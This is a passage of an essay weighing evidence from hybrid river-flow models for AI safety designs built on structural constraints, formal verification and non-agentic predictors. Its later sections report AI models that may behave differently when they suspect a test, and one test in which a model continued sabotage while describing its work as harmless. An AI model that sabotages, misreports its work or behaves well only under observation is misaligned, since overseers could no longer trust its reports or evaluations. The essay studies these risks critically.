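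When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let only β vary in the sensible British model, it was slightly more accurate than with fixed parameters but less accurate than with all eight varying. Changing one parameter daily evidently could not compensate for all of the model's errors. The network's entropy was higher than when all eight varied, which they interpret as a sign that the network was being used to correct the whole model through that one parameter. If so, entropy can be high even when the equations still constrain the output strongly, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how much physics has been lost.

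Limiting daily parameters still leaves a hybrid some flexibility. The HBV hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV side by side, and copies with different fixed release rates can imitate many flow patterns. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest that these copies provided flexibility that their own hybrid had to get from daily parameters. They also argue that a model with enough interacting stores becomes hard to distinguish from an LSTM. However, the fixed copies still follow the same equations during an unprecedented storm, while a daily parameter can change in response to the storm.

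Whether a second store helps also depends on whether the network has a memory of its own. In Wang and Gupta's mass-conserving networks, the stores are the only memory, because the rates at which water leaves them depend on what they hold and on the day's conditions. Among the networks that included snow information, the median score on their rescaled KGE rose from 0.78 with one store to 0.82 with two, but reached only 0.83 with five. In the British study, a single bucket was enough, probably because its LSTM could remember a year of weather.

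### What more freedom gives up

Parameters that change daily can correct real faults in the equations, such as HBV's lack of a growing season. A modeler who doesn't allow them has to accept those faults or write better equations. But each daily parameter moves part of the prediction from the equations back to the network, and the argument for using hybrids outside their training data was that the network wouldn't need to extrapolate because of the equations.

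A hybrid model conserves water whatever its parameters are, but it may break other physical rules. With a fixed release rate, a fuller store always releases more water, which probably explains much of the hybrid's success with extreme floods. If the network can lower the rate as the store fills, a fuller store may not release more. The two parameters that vary daily in the HBV hybrid don't affect this rule for the groundwater stores, but a release rate that varied daily would.

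A warmer climate creates a similar risk. Suppose warming raises PET by 8%, and a network sets a factor that multiplies evaporation. If the network has learned to raise this factor on warm days because they were usually sunny, it may raise it from 0.80 to 0.95. Evaporation then increases by 28% instead of 8%, if the soil has enough water. The equations still balance, but the learned factor brings back the error they were supposed to prevent, which is treating warmth as if it were sunshine.

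The few tests that compare different amounts of freedom under new conditions have mixed results. Daily parameters improved predictions in withheld American regions and for extreme floods, but worsened them in South America. The right amount of freedom probably depends on how wrong the equations are and how well the training data cover the new conditions.

### The missing experiment

Both British studies tested their models on the same basins in later years. They show that a model with the wrong structure can predict well under familiar conditions, where a plain LSTM also does well. Built-in knowledge is supposed to help in a new region, a record flood or a warmer climate, and neither study shows how a model would perform in those conditions if its learned part bypassed the structure.

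A direct test would attach identical networks to the sensible model, the single bucket and NonSense, and compare them in withheld regions, on withheld floods and in a warmer period. If the sensible hybrid lost much less accuracy than the other two, its particular equations would explain the advantage. If the single bucket did as well as the sensible hybrid, conservation and storage would be enough, and most of HBV's detail would be unnecessary for predicting flow. If all three lost as much accuracy as the LSTM, their predictions would depend mostly on the networks. Repeating the test with fixed parameters and with parameters that change daily would show how much the networks can vary the parameters before the benefit disappears.

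The 2026 studies came close to this experiment but did not run it. Bohl and colleagues tested a hybrid in a warmer climate, but with only one set of equations. Wang and Gupta compared many structures, but fitted each model to a single basin's record. The earlier flood test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also used only the HBV hybrid, even though several of the same researchers had built the NonSense model.

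The closest evidence comes from the hourly flood model of Yang and colleagues, where adding a fast path to the river barely changed the overall score but reduced the errors in flood peaks. This is only a partial test, because both versions were sensible and the training data included large floods. Still, it is what we would expect if a network can compensate for a missing process on ordinary days but not during extreme floods.

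## What the record implies for structurally constrained AI systems

Some AI researchers hope to make advanced AI systems safe by building limits into their design instead of relying only on training and testing. Hydrology seems to offer them some support, because river models with built-in equations often lost less accuracy than purely data-driven ones in new regions and warmer years. The argument from rivers to AI systems needs three premises:

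1. Embedded structure made river models more reliable outside their training data.
2. Designers can give AI systems structure of a comparable kind.
3. The reasons why structure helped with rivers also apply to the behavior of AI systems.

If all three are true, AI systems with built-in structure should behave better than others on out-of-distribution inputs. No experiment has tested this argument as a whole, so any comparison between river models and AI systems is an inference.

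### A narrower first premise

Shen and colleagues stated the first premise strongly in 2023, crediting hybrids with better extrapolation than purely data-driven learning. Later tests support a narrower claim. The hybrid lost less accuracy than the LSTM in withheld regions, but it had no such advantage in snowy basins in a warmer climate, probably partly because of HBV's melt rule. Requiring a model to conserve water did not by itself improve predictions of extreme floods, and penalizing a lake model for breaking a physical law made almost no difference when the model was moved to a new climate. The equations seem to have helped when they described the important process roughly correctly and the network could not easily override them.

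More varied training data may provide some of the same benefit, which weakens the case for structure in AI systems that learn from enormous datasets. But even an LSTM trained on hundreds of basins apparently confused warmth with sunshine, because the two usually rise together. An AI system could make the same mistake with any two things that nearly always coincide in its training. For example, if users reward an assistant only for answers that are both true and welcome, it could learn either to give true answers or to give welcome ones, and nobody would know which until the truth was unwelcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behavior in training and testing but not in use.

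### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals that would pair an AI system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

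Suppose an AI system operates a reservoir's gates, and the specification is that water must never flow over the top of the dam. If the world model caps the river's inflow at 500 cubic meters a second, the verifier can prove that a controller able to release that much is safe. But if a storm brings 800 cubic meters a second, the surplus of 300 would fill 10 million cubic meters of spare capacity in a little over nine hours, and the dam would overflow. The proof would be valid, but it would rest on a false limit on inflow. An LSTM would be a dangerous world model here because the verifier could treat the LSTM's prediction ceiling as the largest possible flood.

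Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that cover every relevant effect and, where possible, err on the side of caution. A designer might therefore assume a flow of 1,000 cubic meters a second. The controller may then have to keep the reservoir too empty to supply water in a dry summer.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because test results may stop applying when conditions change. A million miles of safe driving suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. Powerful AI systems will also create new situations, so the researchers think designers should assume that conditions will change.

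A verifier that checks every action before the system takes it resembles HBV's equations in the hybrid, which always apply because they come after the network. The second premise is plausible for systems built this way, if someone can write the world model and the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct.

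Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such work in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. In November 2025, after several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations, ARIA (2025) announced that it would move away from a planned track of machine-learning research and put more effort into mathematical tools. It now plans a toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and other products. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can often state exactly what a program or chip should do.

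### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero, which is developing the system, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). The design limits the last two but not intelligence.

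The main constraint is that the training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after the system makes a prediction, so training never rewards a prediction for changing events. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this consequence-invariant training. The system also learns from statements that come with their context. A company's claim that its product is safe counts as evidence of what the company claims, and the system must separately estimate whether the product is safe.

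Developers could use this predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. If an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the probability that the patch will do harm, and a separate layer blocks the patch if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1%, the layer would block a patch with an estimated 0.3% probability of harm.

HBV's equations fix how water moves, whereas nothing in the Scientist AI design fixes the content of the predictor's theories. The design does, however, call for keeping every theory that fits the data, which the river networks did not do. Suppose that evaporation rises by 20 mm for each degree in the training records, and that warmth and sunshine always rise together. The records then fit the theory that warmth causes the whole increase, the theory that sunshine does, and any mixture of the two. If a basin warms by 4 °C without extra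 sunshine, these theories predict an increase of anywhere from 0 to 80 mm. An LSTM gives a single figure, perhaps 80 mm, whereas an ideal Scientist AI would report a wide range.

A real system would be a neural network that approximates this ideal, and its uncertainty estimates could also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the single best solution of its training objective. Even if they are right, a better fit to the objective doesn't guarantee sensible behavior on unfamiliar inputs. One mass-conserving neural network for modeling rivers gave more implausible responses after longer training.

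*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by LawZero's researchers and others, presents a formal safety argument that such a predictor can honestly predict agents and their actions without choosing its outputs to achieve goals. LawZero states that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. A river model has no goals to hide, so all its mistakes are honest. Hydrology therefore mostly provides evidence about the risk that a predictor with no hidden goals will be wrong about an unfamiliar situation, which this safety case does not cover.

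### What makes Hamiltonian networks generalize

Researchers have also tried to find out which built-in assumptions help in other areas of machine learning. A Hamiltonian neural network predicts the motion of objects such as pendulums and springs. It outputs one number, the energy H, for each combination of position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from two equations of classical mechanics:

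$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

These equations keep H constant, whatever the network has learned:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt} + \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = 0$$

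Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, tested whether conservation of energy explains the accuracy of Hamiltonian neural networks, as many researchers had thought. On simulated motions 20 times as long as those in training, they compared these networks with neural ODEs, which learn how positions and velocities change without built-in mechanics. For the same prediction error, the two kinds of network violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy it has learned, which may differ from the true energy.

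A penalty that pushed neural ODEs toward Hamiltonian form brought almost no benefit either. Most of the Hamiltonian networks' advantage came from a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity, which leaves only the acceleration to learn. With this assumption added, neural ODEs matched Hamiltonian networks on many systems. A gap remained for systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the formula for motion.

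When friction removes energy from a system, the rule about velocity still holds but conservation of energy does not, and Hamiltonian networks without a friction term fitted such systems poorly. The pattern seems similar for rivers. Requiring models to conserve water did little for flood predictions, while the rule that a fuller store releases more water probably helped a good deal. A designer who credits the wrong assumption for a model's success may carry it over to a new system and leave out the useful one.

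### Special training methods against plain training

Many methods for handling unfamiliar inputs change how a network trains and leave its architecture alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of them with plain training, which minimizes the average error over all the training data. The networks had to classify images from a domain absent from training, such as cartoons after training on photographs, paintings and sketches. The comparison covered seven datasets and required 45,900 trained networks. The table gives the average accuracy, depending on which data the researchers used to choose each method's settings:

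| Data used to choose settings | Plain training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| The test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point. One dataset, a set of colored digits, shows how a reasonable assumption can still fail to help. The link between a digit's color and its label changes from one domain to another, and a method called invariant risk minimization is meant to make networks ignore such unstable links. When the researchers used data from the test domain to choose settings, this method scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The method suited the problem, but a developer without data from the new domain would not have found the settings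 that made it work.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every such method relies on an untestable assumption about what stays the same between domains. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, suggest that the methods' success depends largely on the balance between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommend plain training with a limit on complexity. They also recommend choosing settings by holding out one training domain at a time, although this way of choosing settings gave lower scores in the earlier comparison. If they are right, HBV's equations may help partly by keeping the learned relationship simple, regardless of the hydrology they contain.

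These experiments are old by the standards of machine learning, and their image classifiers were tiny compared with current frontier models. They are also weaker evidence about rules built into a network's architecture, because the methods they tested changed only the training.

### Symmetry at larger scale

Research on symmetry does test architecture, and it addresses the objection that enough data makes built-in structure unnecessary. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms and leaves its energy unchanged. An equivariant network obeys this rule by design, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples.

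In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared equivariant and ordinary networks on the motion of interacting rigid bodies. The equivariant networks needed less data, but the ordinary ones could close that gap with enough training on altered copies of the examples. For any given amount of computation, though, the equivariant networks were still more accurate.

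Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can grow with scale. They trained networks to predict energies and forces in molecules, using up to 34 million examples, and fitted the error L to a power law in the computation C:

$$L(C) = F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

In these experiments, architecture changed the exponent γ as well as F. Most theory and experience had suggested that it changes only F, so that a better design stays ahead by a constant factor. With hypothetical exponents of 0.1 and 0.2, a thousand times more computation would cut one network's error to 50% of its original value and the other's to 25%. Networks with richer built-in symmetry had larger exponents, even when the researchers measured computation in hours of training time, which puts equivariant networks at a disadvantage because they use the hardware less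 efficiently.

They also tried encouraging symmetry through the loss, by adding the errors on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This did not seem to help as much as building the symmetry into the network. The result is consistent with the weak results of physical penalties in lake models.

The study is good evidence that data don't always replace built-in structure, but it is a limited guide to unfamiliar conditions. The test molecules came from the same dataset as the training molecules, and each network had to fit on a single graphics processor. The rotation rule also holds exactly for molecules, and the training data came from calculations, without the measurement errors that affect a water balance. Structure in AI systems would more often resemble HBV's melt rule, which is useful but only roughly right.

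### What carries over to AI systems

A constraint guarantees only the property it governs. An agent barred from deleting files can still overwrite them with blank ones. Similarly, a neural network that models river flow can conserve water and still predict far too much evapotranspiration when the weather warms. Designers therefore have to ask which harmful behaviors a constraint allows even when the system obeys it strictly.

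A false built-in assumption can do harm because the system can't override it. An LSTM can learn to correct for snow that the gauges missed, but a model constrained to conserve water cannot. A verifier with a faulty world model would approve some dangerous actions and reject some useful ones for as long as the fault remained.

The learned part of a system can also defeat a constraint's purpose without violating the constraint. Suppose a rule forbids a self-driving car from passing within two meters of a pedestrian, and a neural network identifies the pedestrians. If the network mistakes a person in an unusual costume for a signpost, the car can pass within half a meter of that person and still obey the rule. A proof about the car's steering would remain valid. Hybrid hydrology models have shown a more thorough version of this problem. A network adjusted the parameters of nonsensical equations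 until they predicted river flow well.

AI developers can't detect such compensation from good performance alone. They could look for it as the hydrologists did, by replacing a constraint with a meaningless one and repeating their tests. If the system did just as well, including on unfamiliar inputs, the original constraint would have contributed little to its performance.

### No equation for good behavior

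The third premise is the weakest because AI designers have no agreed equation for good behavior, whereas the water balance is a known law and a gauge measures the quantity that a hydrological model should predict. Bengio and colleagues think it is apparently impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every possible case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes.

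Dalrymple and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but point to existing theoretical proposals and to definitions that work in a particular context. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of specifications learned from data. A learned specification would bring back part of the original problem, because it would also have to extrapolate to cases unlike its training data.

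*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates which kinds of knowledge people can turn into verified programs. A physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their own brain uses to recognize a parent's face. Much of what people know about acceptable conduct seems more like recognizing a face.

The lack of a gauge also makes errors harder to find. Hydrologists had 24 years of flow measurements to compare with the LSTM's predictions, so they could see that the predictions became too low in warmer years. Nobody has a similar record of how much harm an AI system's advice caused, or of what would have happened without it. AI systems may also have to withstand deliberate attacks, unlike models that predict rivers. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people and other AI systems may actively search for inputs that defeat an AI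 system's safety measures. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Models that suspect a test

Tests on withheld regions work because an LSTM cannot detect that it is being tested and processes a withheld basin the same way as any other, whereas frontier AI models may detect a test and behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines such models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. Tests may not show when agents will misbehave, and UK AISI names models' awareness of being tested as an important limitation of its results. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, a low failure rate in testing may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even if the test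 inputs are new to it.

A model's account of its own work may not help either. In one of the institute's tests, models continued a task whose earlier steps already included sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected.

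This difference between rivers and AI systems counts in favor of some kinds of structure. An agent that lacks the password to a bank account lacks it whether or not it suspects a test. A limit that the model can't influence doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, whereas good habits acquired in training might. But developers would still need to test whether the agent could get the password some other way, and its suspicions could distort those tests.

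### The case for optimism

The best reason for optimism is that HBV's equations reduced the loss of accuracy in most of the withheld regions, even though they leave out several important processes. If approximate structure can help, AI designers may not need a complete theory of good behavior. A few relevant limits, placed where the learned part can't override them, might prevent many failures on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers already know how to state some of these limits, such as which files a program may open or how much money it may spend.

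According to the work on symmetry, exact structure can also become more valuable as networks grow. AI may also greatly reduce the work of verification. ARIA's revised plan cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If agents can also prove that such programs meet their specifications, engineers could replace many learned components with verified ones, leaving less for a network to extrapolate.

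### The case for doubt

HBV's equations describe what the model predicts. By contrast, the limits that engineers can state exactly for an AI system mostly concern its permissions and resources, and the system can deceive people or give bad advice without breaking them. Engineers may therefore find it easiest to build in structure where it is least needed.

Hydrologists also judged structure mainly by median scores, and a difference of a few hundredths in NSE can make a hybrid the better choice for a new region. But safety depends on rare, severe failures, and even the best river models made large errors on the rarest floods. An AI system that was better on average but failed that badly in extreme cases would not meet the standard Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, which is at least as strict as the one for aircraft and nuclear plants.

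*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also raises a mathematical objection, proving that any algorithm that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, then acts dangerously if labeled safe and safely if labeled unsafe. The paper adds that restricting the algorithm to a small collection of agents doesn't help, because deciding which agents belong in the collection is essentially the same problem.

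This objection seems weaker against guaranteed safe AI than it first appears. A cautious verifier would label an agent safe only when it has a correct proof, and label all others unsafe. It can't label the contrary agent safe, because that agent would then be dangerous and no correct proof of its safety could exist. So it must label the agent unsafe, and its unavoidable mistake is to reject a harmless agent. Developers can tolerate such mistakes if they design systems to be easy to verify, much as the hybrid's modelers chose equations they could differentiate. The theorem doesn't show how many useful systems a cautious verifier would reject, and a correct proof would still cover only the harms in the specification and the effects in the world model.
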